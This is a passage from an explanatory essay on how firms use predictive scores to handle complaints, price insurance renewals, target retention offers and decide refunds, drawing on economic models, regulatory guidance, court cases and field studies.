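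A customer escalates only when the extra money is worth the trouble. Suppose a first-level agent can give a $20 voucher, and customers value the time and irritation of reaching a manager at $50. A customer with a $60 loss would gain only $40 more by escalating, so she takes the voucher, while one with a $200 loss would gain $180 more and carries on. The firm saves $40 on the first customer without refusing her anything.

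*Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an early abstract of the work, models a firm that must honour legitimate complaints but otherwise wants to pay out as little as possible. The best structure has several tiers, but tiers are profitable only if customers find escalation enough of a hassle. More hassle leads to higher prices and profits, and the firm gives its first-level agents more authority when the product is expensive. The published article states the main result more cautiously, saying that a firm "can be more profitable" with tiers.

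Dukes and Zhu also studied complaints departments at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and interviewed call centre managers. Most of the departments had at least two levels of agents, according to *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), their account for general readers. One call centre in India, for a seller of language courses, did not allow its first-level agents to give any refunds. Callers who insisted on one had to phone the American headquarters during office hours.

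These interviews are good evidence that firms cap what front-line staff can pay, but weaker evidence of why, since the claim about profit comes from the model. Dukes and Zhu accept that queues are sometimes unavoidable, because calls arrive at random, and that hassle also stops false claims. For example, a customer who has to bring a supposedly broken laptop to the shop can't easily lie about it.

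The hassle of seeking a refund sorts customers partly by how much they have lost, which is a defensible reason to treat them differently, but also by how hard they find it to press a complaint. Dukes and Zhu note that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs, and would then receive lower refunds on average. A score that predicts who will contest a charge can leave out the size of the loss, so two customers who have each lost $200 can get different offers before either has complained.

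A score can also make hassle cheaper for the firm to use. A maddening phone menu for everybody annoys the people who will write to a regulator about it, but a firm with a score can put likely complainers straight through to a manager and make the process worse for the rest. In the example of a thousand claims, if an extra form cut the quiet group's chance of contesting from 5 to 2 percent, the firm would save another $13,500, more than the $10,000 it gained by targeting.

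Chen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that insurers pay small claims in full and cut large ones. In their model, the policyholder never contests the payment. After a loss, the insurer decides what fraction of the payment to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last in investigation, negotiation and reputation. The insurer keeps cutting until the next small cut would cost as much as it saves. On a small claim, even the first cut isn't worth making.

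Both theories say that small amounts aren't worth the trouble of a dispute, but they differ on whose trouble matters. In Dukes and Zhu's theory, it is the customer's, so customers abandon small losses. In Chen and colleagues' theory, it is the insurer's, so the insurer doesn't try to reduce small claims. Which matters more probably depends on the business. A call centre can refuse a $60 refund without effort, but an adjuster has to work to argue down the price of a roof. A contest score would reduce that work by predicting which arguments will be short.

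Insurers have a legitimate reason to examine claims closely, because some are fraudulent. Bourgeon and Picard (2014), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, argue that some nitpicking can benefit society. If an insurer can pay less on the honest claims it audits, audits pay for themselves more often, so the insurer audits more and fewer people cheat. Chen and colleagues reply that the high success rate of complaints suggests insurers often cut honest claims. Complaint records can't settle whether they do, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Either way, Bourgeon and Picard's argument doesn't support cutting only the claims of people who won't object.

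### The same score used to correct mistakes

A firm can also use a contest score to find its own errors. Suppose an electricity company's model flags a hundred customers as likely to dispute their latest bill. Staff check the bills before anyone calls and find that thirty are wrong because of a faulty batch of meters. The company corrects them, which spares thirty customers an argument. So far, the company has done nothing objectionable.

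But the same meters have also produced wrong bills for four hundred customers with low scores. If the company corrects all 430 bills, it has used the score to detect a fault, but if it corrects only the thirty sent to likely complainers, it has placated the people who would have exposed that fault. Whether the score's use is benign or harmful therefore depends on whether unlikely complainers get the same correction for the same error.

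Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asks for something close to this. Its *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) describes firms putting things right "without the customer having to raise a complaint". In one example of good practice, a firm lost several similar cases at the Financial Ombudsman, which rules on customers' complaints. The firm then identified other customers with the same problem and investigated whether it owed them money too. The FCA's handbook likewise tells firms to consider redress exercises that may include "contacting customers who have not complained".

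The guidance does not require equal correction every time. A firm may decide, "based on reasonable evidence", to deal with an issue only as customers complain about it. This is sensible for trivial losses, since tracing everyone could cost more than the refunds. But it also means that only customers who complain get paid, so its fairness depends heavily on how honestly the firm decides which losses are trivial.

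Firms can fail the test without meaning to. If the electricity company's staff check only high-scoring bills, and the fault isn't obviously in the meters, they may never learn about the other four hundred. The company would then correct every error it knew of but leave most errors in place. To pass, it also has to check a random sample of low-scoring bills just as carefully and follow up what it finds. It can still help likely complainers first, provided the others don't wait much longer or miss a deadline in the meantime.

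### When it stops paying

The rule so far ignores the value of a customer's future business. In the example, the low offer saves the firm an average of $275 for each unlikely complainer. If a customer's future business is worth $1,500, that saving disappears once about 18 percent of these customers leave because of the offer. Firms that depend on customers staying for years have less tiered complaints departments and pay more redress, Zhu told the University of Minnesota, although they probably charge higher prices to make up for it. Where customers have few alternatives, the threat of losing them is weaker. Dukes and Zhu point to United Airlines, which remained highly profitable and lost no noticeable market share after a video of a bumped passenger being dragged off a flight spread in 2017.

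Reputation also protects customers only from mistreatment they notice, and competition has the same limit. Buyers can compare premiums, but not how an insurer will treat them after a loss. Chen and colleagues find that even under perfect competition, insurers cut payments unless they can commit in advance not to. An insurer that can commit, for instance by publishing standards for reviewing claims, doesn't cut payments at all. In the version of the model with a single insurer, committing also raises the insurer's earnings, because customers who expect cuts won't pay as much for cover. That result assumes buyers foresee the cuts. Real buyers may not, and an insurer whose customers don't expect cuts has little to gain from committing.

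Large penalties work by raising c. In *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?*, Asmat and Tennyson (2014) studied American car insurance claims from accidents between 1972 and 1997. During that period, states differed in whether policyholders could sue for extra damages over bad-faith handling. In states that allowed these suits, settlements were higher and insurers were less likely to underpay. These results are averages, so they don't show whether the increase reached quiet claimants or went mainly to those who looked ready to sue.

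Under the decision rule, whether a firm gains by treating likely complainers better seems to depend on the size of the penalty. If $300 is at stake and a contest costs the firm less than $75, the firm does best to underpay everyone, including people with an 80 percent chance of contesting. It does best to pay everyone in full, including people with a 5 percent chance of contesting, only if a contest costs it more than $5,700, or nineteen times the underpayment. Between those two figures, its cheapest policy is to pay the likely complainers in full and underpay the rest. A moderate penalty that applies only when somebody contests can therefore move a firm from underpaying everyone to underpaying only the people who are unlikely to contest.

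## Renewal prices that rise for people unlikely to switch or complain

Car and home insurance policies usually last a year or less, so an insurer has to quote each customer a new price at every renewal. Choosing that price is like choosing between a full and a low settlement offer, except that the insurer mainly worries that the customer will switch.

### How a demand model enters the price

Suppose two customers each pay $500 a year for cover that costs the insurer $450 in expected claims and expenses. Costs have not changed, but the insurer is considering a $40 increase. Using a demand model fitted to past renewals, the insurer calculates:

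expected margin = P(customer stays at that price) × (price − cost)

| | Chance of staying at $500 | Chance of staying at $540 | Expected margin at $500 | Expected margin at $540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 93% | $47.50 | $83.70 |
| Bea | 80% | 40% | $40.00 | $36.00 |

The increase would gain the insurer $36.20 on Ann but lose it $4 on Bea, so it charges Ann $540 and Bea $500, although they cost the same to insure. The increase would stop being profitable if Ann's chance of staying fell below about 53 percent.

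If the insurer raises Ann's premium by 8 percent at each renewal, the premium will be about $735 after five renewals, even if the cost of insuring her never changes. Raising the price at each renewal for customers who stay is called *price walking*.

The calculation also includes the cost of complaints. Suppose Ann is still 93 percent likely to stay at $540 but has a 30 percent chance of complaining about the increase, and a complaint costs the insurer $150 to handle. The expected margin at $540 drops by $45, to $38.70, so the insurer earns more by keeping her at $500. Ann gets the lower price though she is no more likely to leave. An insurer can get this result without a separate contest score by including past complaints among the inputs to its demand model.

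NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) describes three ways insurers can use the model's output to set a premium. It takes them from Towers Watson, a consultancy that sells such software. All three methods start from a cost-based price, which American insurers normally calculate with a *rating plan*, a formula that multiplies a base rate by factors for things like age, territory and type of car.

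*Ratebook optimization* adjusts the factors already in the plan. If costs justify a factor of 0.90 for drivers in their sixties in one territory, and the demand model shows they rarely leave, the insurer might use 0.95. *Hybrid optimization* adds a new factor taken from the demand model. Ann and Bea could match on everything that predicts claims and still have factors of 1.08 and 1.00. *Individual price optimization* replaces the table of factors with a price for each policy, based on its cost and the customer's expected demand. The NAIC paper describes this form as probably more common in other American industries and in insurance abroad.

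The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, defends ratebook optimization on the ground that customers with the same risk profile still pay the same premium. This is true almost by definition, because the NAIC paper defines a risk profile as the set of characteristics that the rating plan uses to calculate a premium. But all the drivers in their sixties now pay more, relative to what they cost to insure, than drivers in classes that shop around. The smaller the classes become, the closer ratebook optimization comes to pricing each person separately.

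Towers Watson also said that its demand models "do not describe which customers shop more or less", only how likely a customer is to renew or accept a quote. Ann pays the extra $40 whether a model predicts how much she shops around or how likely she is to renew.

### The objection from American regulators

Nearly every American state requires that rates for personal insurance not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under two of the NAIC's model laws, price differences are unfairly discriminatory when they don't equitably reflect differences in expected losses and expenses, and Ann's extra $40 doesn't reflect a difference in either.

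The white paper recommends that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage. It then lists four practices that it considers, at a minimum, inconsistent with the ban on unfair discrimination:

- using price elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly customers react to a change in price;
- using a customer's propensity to shop for insurance;
- adjusting for retention at an individual level;
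- using a policyholder's "propensity to ask questions or file complaints".

Only the last item is about contesting, and it covers more than complaints. An insurer would also violate it by giving someone a lower premium because they had phoned to ask how it calculated their previous one. The paper doesn't name an insurer that had done this.

The paper is advice that each state can choose whether to follow, and it doesn't recommend that every premium equal the actuaries' estimate of cost. An insurer may, for good reason, choose a rate between the current one and the one its costs indicate. It may also phase in a large change over several renewals, a practice known as *capping*. If Ann's cost-based premium jumped from $500 to $800, for instance, the insurer could charge $600 this year and more later. Capping can protect customers from a sudden increase, but an insurer could also use it to treat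 people differently by basing the pace of the change on how likely each customer is to leave.

By the time an NAIC task force adopted the paper on 19 November 2015, fourteen states and the District of Columbia had issued bulletins or otherwise set out a policy on price optimization, and New York had opened an inquiry. Maryland gave insurers until 1 January 2015 to stop using it and refile their rates, and Ohio gave them until the end of June 2015. California told insurers to remove the effect of price optimization from their next filings. Vermont required them to disclose whether factors unrelated to risk helped determine the final premium. Washington pointed out in its notice that a customer's unwillingness to shop around does not make that customer more expensive to insure.

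Insurers replied that critics were attacking individual price optimization, whereas insurers set rates using the ratebook form. Robert Hartwig, then president of the industry's Insurance Information Institute, said that the process merely made pricing more precise and did not discriminate unfairly. State regulators had received few filings that identified price optimization. The paper offers two explanations other than rare use: insurers may not have disclosed it clearly, or may have used it outside the rating plans they filed. In a 2013 survey of 73 insurers by the software company Earnix, 45 percent of the large ones said they used some form of price optimization. Earnix had an interest in making its product look popular, but the figure suggests that the practice was not rare among large insurers.

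The Casualty Actuarial Society also argued that price optimization could keep premiums stable. A new risk model often changes many factors slightly, and these changes can compound into a large increase for one household. The Consumer Federation of America answered that there was no evidence of greater stability, and that insurers had been choosing rates below the indicated ones for decades without optimization. Its answer seems right on this point, since an insurer can limit sudden increases by applying one cap to everybody, without estimating who would leave.

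The two sides also disagreed over whether poorer customers shop around less. In Hartwig's poll, 68 percent of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61 percent of those with incomes above $100,000. The Insurance Research Council found that 21 percent of households with incomes below $20,000 had shopped in the past year, against 26 percent of those with $100,000 or more. Both results can be right, because the surveys measured different things. Whether people have shopped recently matters more for price walking, since someone may compare prices carefully when buying a policy and then renew it for ten years without looking.

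### Allstate's plan in Maryland

Around 2013, Allstate asked Maryland's regulator to approve a car insurance plan in which the pace of price changes depended partly on how likely customers were to leave. Many customers were due an increase or a reduction based on their risk, and a "retention model" would help decide how much of that change each one got. The model used dozens of variables about customers' willingness to pay and likelihood of cancelling.

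Maryland rejected the plan. Years later The Markup, a technology news organization, and Consumer Reports statistically analyzed the filing, and Consumer Reports (2020) summarized the results in a letter to state insurance commissioners. Customers who were due an increase and already paid the highest premiums, about $1,900 every six months, were among those who would have faced rises of up to 20 percent, or $380. Drivers with cheaper policies who were due equally large increases would have paid at most 5 percent more. The high-premium group was more likely to be middle-aged.

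Allstate's plan would also have capped each price reduction at half a percent, or $9.50 on a $1,900 premium, even for customers who were due to save thousands of dollars. Older people were overrepresented among the customers who would have missed out on larger reductions.

Consumer Reports infers that Allstate expected people with cheap policies to shop around and people with expensive ones to stay. The proposed prices are consistent with this, but they don't by themselves show why Allstate chose them. Insurers have legitimate reasons to phase in large price changes, but an ordinary cap doesn't explain why one driver's limit should be 5 percent and another's 20. Geoffrey Cabin, a Maryland regulator, objected that the plan failed to limit increases equally for people with the same risk.

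The Maryland record shows that Allstate explored the method and the regulator stopped it. Georgia, Utah and Colorado also rejected Allstate's retention plans, and the company withdrew one in Louisiana. But Consumer Reports found that ten other states had let Allstate adopt plans with retention models. Those adoptions are stronger evidence of use, but they don't show that the plans had the same limits as Maryland's, or what customers paid under them. The letter warns that insurers' data may include a customer's propensity to complain, but it doesn't report finding that variable in Allstate's filing.

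### Two cases about loyalty discounts in Australia

Australian court records describe a demand model that an insurer applied to its customers. The records come from the later of two cases that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial conduct regulator, brought against subsidiaries of Insurance Australia Group (IAG). Both cases concern insurers that promised discounts and then raised the prices to which the discounts applied, but only the later one involved predicting customers' behaviour.

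That case ended in June 2023 with a A$40 million penalty against Insurance Australia Limited. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023), describes a "cupping mechanism" that limited how far a premium could fall from one year to the next. In an invented example, a customer paid A$1,000 last year, and this year's price is A$1,100 before a 25 percent discount, which would reduce it to A$825. If the insurer limits the fall to 10 percent, the premium must be at least A$900, so the algorithm raises the starting price to A$1,200 and takes 25 percent off that. The customer's certificate shows a 25 percent discount, correctly calculated from the raised price.

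Between March 2014 and September 2019, the mechanism raised premiums about 1,785,000 times on about 705,000 policies under the NRMA brand. Customers missed out on A$60.2 million in discounts, or about A$34 per increase. Few people would fight over A$34, and according to the judgment, even a customer who checked the figures on the certificate could not have seen the problem. IAG's *ASIC civil penalty Federal Court judgment* describes the failure as "self-identified", so complaints don't appear to have exposed it.

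The insurer admitted breaking the law, refunded customers and agreed to the penalty. Justice Abraham found that one consideration in approving the mechanism was the profit the company might lose without it, according to ASIC's *23-179MR IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023). But the algorithm applied equally to everyone whose premium would otherwise have fallen too far, whether or not they were likely to leave.

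In August 2023 ASIC sued again, this time over home insurance under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. The defendants, Insurance Australia Limited and a sister company, Insurance Manufacturers of Australia, renewed more than a million of the policies between 2017 and 2022, according to ASIC (2023). ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) alleges a practice that closely matches the example of Ann and Bea. It alleges that the insurers used a demand model to predict how likely each customer was to renew at different premiums. They then gave larger percentage increases to customers more likely to renew at higher prices, and smaller ones to customers less likely to, before subtracting the loyalty discount.

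A larger increase in the starting price could offset a loyalty discount. Suppose two customers each had a starting price of A$1,000 last year. The newer customer gets a 4 percent increase and no discount, so she pays A$1,040. The long-standing customer gets a 12 percent increase and then a 10 percent loyalty discount, so she pays A$1,008. Her renewal notice shows a discount of A$112, but she pays only A$32 less than the newer customer.

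ASIC alleges that the models generally rated long-standing customers as more likely to renew. It is less definite about prices, alleging that the process led to larger increases for these customers, tended to do so, or "may have tended to" do so. Its legal claim is that the insurers misled customers about their discounts and failed to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. A win for ASIC would not make it generally unlawful for Australian insurers to charge people more because they are unlikely to leave.

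In a parallel class action, which also covers NRMA home policies, Insurance Australia Limited's *Defence* (2025), filed jointly with its sister company, admits that both insurers used modelling to estimate how likely customers were to renew at different percentage changes in premium. The modelling may have used about 50 to 80 factors at a time. Until September 2021 these included how long the customer had held a policy. The insurers didn't apply the results to homes they deemed a flood risk or, for some brands, to customers in hardship. They stopped using the process for SGIO and SGIC around December 2022, and for NRMA and RACV in October and November 2023, a few months after ASIC sued.

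The insurers deny misleading anyone. Insurance Australia Limited says that the demand model was only one input and that business rules limited price changes, partly based on how long the customer had been with the insurer. This defence could hold if the rules were tight enough for long-standing customers to keep the whole benefit of the discount. To check this, someone would have to recalculate the premiums without the demand model and compare them with those actually charged. ASIC alleges that the insurers did not know how far tenure affected individual premiums.

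The liability hearing ended on 1 May 2026, after a February ruling that let the insurers keep disputed documents privileged. Justice Anderson reserved judgment, and ASIC had reported no decision by the end of August. The firm has admitted using the demand model, but the model's effect on loyalty discounts is still only alleged. Most of the factors named in the pleadings concern tenure and the number of policies a customer holds. Dozens of others are not named, and they may or may not include past complaints.

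### Limiting the renewal price itself

Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. The FCA had earlier found that six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion in total if they had paid the average premium for their risk. It expected the new pricing rules and accompanying measures to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years.

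Under such a rule, Ann's insurer can charge her $540 only if it also quotes $540 to new customers like her, many of whom would buy elsewhere. The insurer now gains little from her reluctance to switch, because her price also depends on what people who are shopping around will accept. The regulator can enforce the rule by comparing the two prices, without understanding the demand model.

Insurers had used high renewal prices to pay for cheap introductory offers, so people who switched every year could expect to pay more once the ban took effect. The gap between what new and long-standing customers pay for the same risk is a better measure of whether the ban worked than average premiums, because British motor premiums rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 as repairs became more expensive.

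The British rule also leaves some room for unequal treatment. It ties the renewal price to the new customer's price but, unlike the American standard, doesn't require either to match cost. It also only caps the renewal price, so an insurer can quote Ann and Bea the same $540 and then offer a discount to whichever of them phones to cancel.

In March 2023, the European supervisor EIOPA issued a supervisory statement on differential pricing in non-life insurance. EIOPA objected to price walking, in which insurers repeatedly raise premiums at renewal for customers who are unlikely to shop around, when neither risk nor the cost of service explains the increase. It relied on existing rules that require insurers to design and review their products with customers' interests in mind, rather than creating a ban like Britain's. It left national supervisors to check that insurers follow those rules.

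## Retention discounts, refunds and customer service

An insurer usually sets a customer's price once or twice a year, but a phone company, newspaper or streaming service that bills monthly can cut one customer's price whenever that customer looks likely to switch.

### Offers to people who are leaving

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways firms try to keep customers. A "reactive" firm offers customers something to stay only after they ask to cancel, while a "proactive" firm makes the offer before they have shown any intention of leaving.

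Reactive offers often appear on the cancellation page. Suppose a subscriber to a $15 streaming service clicks "cancel", and the company asks her why. If she says it costs too much, the company offers her three months at half price. If she says she has no time to watch, it offers to pause her account. The company can learn which offer works best by showing different ones to randomly chosen subscribers, and the vendor Churnkey advertises such controlled experiments for its cancellation pages. Subscribers who never try to cancel won't see these offers, even if they would also like to pay half price.

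Firms usually base proactive offers on a churn score. An early paper by Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues, *Churn Reduction in the Wireless Industry*, used data on nearly 47,000 American subscribers to predict who would leave and decide who should get incentives. More recently, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* calculated a 94.1 percent chance of leaving for a fictional subscriber in IBM's data and showed how much each input raised or lowered the score. It recommends offering month-to-month customers a modest incentive to sign one-year contracts before their risk of leaving rises.

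A high score doesn't mean that an offer will work. Take two groups of 100 customers, and suppose the company offers a $20 credit to everyone who stays. The numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without the offer | 60 | 20 |
| Leave with the offer | 55 | 8 |
| Customers saved | 5 | 12 |
| Customers who stay and collect the credit | 45 | 92 |
| Total cost | $900 | $1,840 |
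| Cost per customer saved | $180 | $153 |

A company that ranks customers by their risk of leaving will offer the credit to group A, where it saves 5 people. In group B it would save 12, because the uplift (the change that the offer causes) is 12 percentage points instead of 5. The cost per customer saved differs much less between the groups, because 80 of the 92 people who collect the credit in group B would have stayed without it.

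The company can avoid that waste by offering the credit only when people try to cancel. Without an early offer, 20 people in group B would try to leave. *Predicting churn*, a page by the vendor Churney, says the same discount can be less than half as effective once customers try to leave. If the credit persuaded only six of the 20 to stay, it would cost the company $120, or $20 for each customer saved. The early offer saves six more people but costs another $1,720, or about $287 for each additional customer saved. If a customer is worth less than that, the company does better to wait, and the 80 people who were never going to leave get no credit.

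Customers can learn to bluff if a firm offers discounts only after they threaten to leave. Paylode's *The hidden financial risk behind discount-driven retention in telecom*, also from a vendor, says many telecom companies let front-line staff give credits to prevent cancellations, and warns of a "save desk" cycle that begins with customers' threats. Someone who doesn't intend to leave can get the discount by phoning and sounding convincing, so these offers partly reward a willingness to argue.

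### Who responds to an offer

In *Retention Futility* (2018), marketing professor Eva Ascarza tested whether the customers most likely to leave are the right ones to target. She analyzed field experiments at a wireless provider and a membership organization, each of which designed a retention campaign and randomly chose which customers would receive it. She compared how many customers left with and without the campaign, and looked for characteristics that went with a strong response, such as recent activity, location and time as a customer.

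The two experiments covered more than 14,000 customers, according to Ascarza's own summary in Harvard Business Review, *Research* (2021). Almost none of the customers who responded strongly were among those at the highest risk of leaving. At the wireless provider, customers' data usage predicted whether the campaign would change their minds. How recently they had engaged with the company predicted only whether they would leave.

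The summary also describes an arts organization, based on one Ascarza worked with, that sent members a small gift with their renewal notice. On average, the gift didn't affect renewals, but it raised them among members who had visited in the past year and lowered them among those who hadn't visited for a long time, perhaps by reminding them how little they used their membership.

Ascarza estimated that spending the same budget on the most responsive customers would have reduced churn by a further 5 percent at one organization and 8 percent at the other. These figures come from simulations using the experimental data (Grewal 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*), so neither organization had yet tried this approach on new customers.

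The Boston Globe tested a rule for choosing which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018, Yang and colleagues cut the price for a randomly chosen group from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks, a saving of $15.52. They used six months of payments and reading habits from about 45,000 subscribers to predict each person's long-term revenue with and without the discount, and derived the rule from these predictions. In July 2019, they applied it in a second trial to a new group of about 95,000 subscribers, while still assigning some offers at random. The second trial included a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and several sizes of discount, and subscribers had to click a button to claim the benefit. Yang and colleagues estimate that the two trials increased revenue by $4–5 million over three years compared with the Globe's previous approach.

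The Globe's data on each subscriber included past complaints. A complaint could therefore have made a subscriber more or less likely to get a discount, depending on how complainers had responded to discounts. The Globe targeted discounts at individual subscribers in the trials, but this doesn't show that it was using them to placate complainers.

A larger study suggests that a customer's response to offers is hard to predict from other data. In *Learning from Many Experiments*, Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analyzed 140 text-message campaigns that a Middle Eastern phone company sent over 96 weeks, using records on about 580,000 customers. Nearly every campaign had a randomly chosen group that received nothing. About two-thirds of the variation in the campaigns' effects came from customer differences that the company's other data did not explain. Customers also responded less when the company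 contacted them more often, and their responsiveness recovered slowly.

The main way for the company to learn who responds was thus to send people offers and watch what they did. Targeting customers on this basis raised revenue modestly on average, and by more than 10 percent in some campaigns. Two customers with the same plan and the same usage could get different offers because one had responded to earlier deals. Ebbes and colleagues suggest that some people may act strategically to get more out of promotions, in which case the company would be rewarding them for it.

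Firms also consider how much a customer is worth. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a model that ranks customers by how much profit an offer would add after its cost, and reports that using it made campaigns more profitable in two field experiments. Suppose a $20 offer would lower two customers' chances of leaving by 12 percentage points each. If one customer would bring in $500 in future profit and the other $50, the offer would add an expected $60 from the first and $6 from the second before its cost, so only the first would get it.

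### Customers who leave because the firm calls

Contacting customers can also make them leave, even when the firm is offering to save them money. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, ran a trial with a South American wireless company. The 64,147 customers had plans costing about $38 a month on average, but they paid about $113 because they used extra credit. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and encouraged them to move to a plan costing $47 or $63. Judging by their past usage, at least one of these plans would have lowered their total bill. Anyone who accepted also got a $15 credit in each of the next three months.

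Only 828 people accepted. Over the following three months, the company lost 10.0 percent of the customers it had called and 6.4 percent of those it hadn't. The calls therefore caused more than 1,900 customers to leave.

Only 5.9 percent of the people who accepted the offer left, a lower rate than in the group that received no call. This difference mostly reflects who accepted, because people who already meant to leave had little reason to take a new plan. An analyst who overlooked this could have declared the campaign a success.

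Ascarza and colleagues think the calls worked against the company in two ways. First, they led customers who were staying out of habit to reconsider their plans, which may have led them to look at competitors too. Even among people who rejected the offer, 8.2 percent changed plans within the company, compared with 6.5 percent of those it never called. Second, the calls drew attention to past bills. "It's a wake-up call," Ascarza told Columbia Business School in *Some customers are best left alone*. The increase in departures was 4.8 percentage points among customers whose usage varied a lot from month to month, and 2.7 points among those with steadier usage.

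This was a single campaign by one company, and some customers may have distrusted a salesperson who said a more expensive plan would save them money. But the result gives firms an uncomfortable incentive not to tell customers that they are overpaying. Customers who don't realize it neither switch nor contest, and telling them may prompt them to do either. If the company used an uplift model trained on this trial to choose whom to call, it would leave out many of these customers. It could do so just to reduce churn, without anyone deciding to exploit people who hadn't noticed what they were paying.

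### Replies to complaints

When something goes wrong, a firm can vary how long customers wait, whether anyone replies and what they get. Call centres often recognize a caller by phone number before anyone answers. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) reports that many then send the call to an agent with the right skills, and that the industry has also adopted "value-based routing", which considers how much the customer is worth. The paper cites a study of 310 firms in which giving priority to the best customers raised profits without harming relations with those in the bottom tier.

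On social media, staff usually can't see what a customer spends, but they can see how many followers the person has. Gunarathne and colleagues collected more than three million tweets sent to seven major US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015, and identified 173,662 new complaints among them. The airlines replied to 46 percent of the complaints, with rates ranging from 36 percent at Southwest to 57 percent at American Airlines.

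Customers with more followers were more likely to get a reply, after accounting for the airline, the day of the week, the subject and wording of the complaint, and how busy the previous hour had been. The odds of a reply (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) rose by 5.5 percent each time the follower count was multiplied by about 2.7. If a complaint from someone with 100 followers had a 50 percent chance of a reply, the same complaint from someone with 10,000 followers would have about a 56 percent chance. The article's main model assumes normally distributed errors, and under that assumption the same coefficient implies a chance of nearly 60 percent. Customers with more followers also got faster replies, but only among those with more than about 600 followers, roughly the top quarter.

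The airlines did not need to predict who would complain, because the complaints had already arrived. A large following makes a complaint more damaging to ignore, so it raises the cost of a contest in the decision rule rather than the probability of one. Having more followers also does not seem to be a sign of a valuable customer. Gunarathne and colleagues surveyed a sample of the complainers and found no evidence that people with more influence on Twitter spent more with the airline.

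The data can't show whether the airlines intended this. Gunarathne and colleagues offer three possible explanations: a company policy, staff who expect blame if a complaint goes viral, and staff who think more highly of popular people. No company had publicly admitted to such a policy, and an Air France-KLM executive denied that the company had one, saying it would backfire. Other firms had been more open about rewarding influence. For a time, American Airlines and Cathay Pacific admitted people to their lounges based on Klout scores, which rated online influence, and the call-centre supplier Genesys built the scores into its software.

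A reply also does not guarantee a remedy. Of the 559 respondents to a separate survey of customers who had received at least two replies, only 11 percent thought the airline had solved their problem, and 53 percent felt worse after the exchange. The study therefore shows unequal attention, but any inequality in refunds or compensation could be larger or smaller.

In *Racial Bias in Customer Service*, the same researchers analyzed more than 57,000 complaints to major American airlines, using facial recognition to estimate each customer's race from their profile picture. Rui (2024) reports that the airlines answered 49.5 percent of complaints from white customers, 50.1 percent from Asian customers and 44.8 percent from Black customers. Black customers were 12 percent less likely to get a reply than otherwise similar white customers, according to Mantica in *Racial discrimination of airline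 customers on Twitter*.

When profile pictures didn't reveal customers' race, the gap disappeared. This suggests that staff were reacting to the pictures rather than to a hidden score or differences in how customers wrote. The researchers recommend hiding profile pictures from the employees who reply, which would cost little. But if an airline trained a model on its past replies to decide which complaints deserve attention, the model could learn the same bias.

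An experiment with hotels supports the finding. Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service* quotes researchers who emailed about 6,000 American hotels from 12 fictitious accounts to ask for restaurant recommendations. The researchers found clear racial discrimination in the replies. Only the senders' names and the traits they suggested varied, so differences in what customers wrote are less likely to explain the result. The emails weren't complaints, though, so the experiment shows unequal service rather than unequal handling of complaints.

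Firms that compensate customers financially may still lose them. *Why Companies Should Not Give Their Customers Discounts After Service Failures* (Weingarden, 2019) summarizes a study in which subscribers who received price-based compensation after a service failure were less likely to renew. Those subscribers may have suffered the worst failures, so the association doesn't prove that the compensation made them less likely to renew.

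### Scores that decide refunds

A firm using a contest score pays likely complainers more to keep them quiet, but one using a refund-risk score may treat a history of refund claims as a sign of fraud.

The fraud-detection company Sift (2025) tells consumers that its models learn from data supplied by thousands of websites and apps, including email addresses, IP addresses, device details and orders. A shopper's score can therefore reflect what they did at other companies, and they may not know which past order affected it.

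Riskified sells a system that decides how to handle a return as soon as the shopper submits a claim. A retailer can refund trusted shoppers instantly, send them a replacement before the original comes back, or let them keep the item. Riskified says one retailer instantly approved more than half of its loyal customers' returns. Shoppers who aren't trusted may have to wait for a warehouse inspection first, which takes more than ten days at some retailers, according to Ynetnews' *Retailers’ tight return controls are hurting good shoppers, AI can fix it*.

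RefundSentry, a smaller vendor, advertises a bigger difference in treatment. Its *Refund method tracking* encourages shops to measure how many high-risk returns end in store credit instead of cash. The company estimates that customers at most online shops running on Shopify's software redeem 65 to 75 percent of the credit they receive. An honest shopper who was owed $100 in cash but got credit would use only $65 to $75 of it on average, and the shop's figures would improve as much as if it had caught a cheat.

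RefundSentry also says that repeat abusers "self-identify", and gives the example of a customer with three cash refunds on three high-risk returns in 90 days. But the "high-risk" label comes from a score. If the score is wrong about a shopper for a lasting reason, such as a shared address, it may be wrong all three times and make an honest customer look like a repeat abuser.

A firm could have both a contest score and a refund-risk score for the same customer. Suppose two shoppers each report that an $80 parcel never arrived, and each has made five earlier complaints. Their contest scores would be a reason to pay them quickly, while their refund-risk scores would be a reason to investigate. If one shopper spends $3,000 a year and the other $100, the firm could use a customer-value score to decide, giving the first an instant refund and asking the second for proof, even though they reported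 the same loss.

There is little public evidence for such combinations. Most descriptions of refund scores come from companies that sell them, and Riskified's and RefundSentry's pages are about detecting abuse, not predicting complaints. These sources show that shops can buy tools to treat the same refund claim differently depending on the customer, but not how often shops use them to placate customers who would complain.

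### Fraud and limited staff

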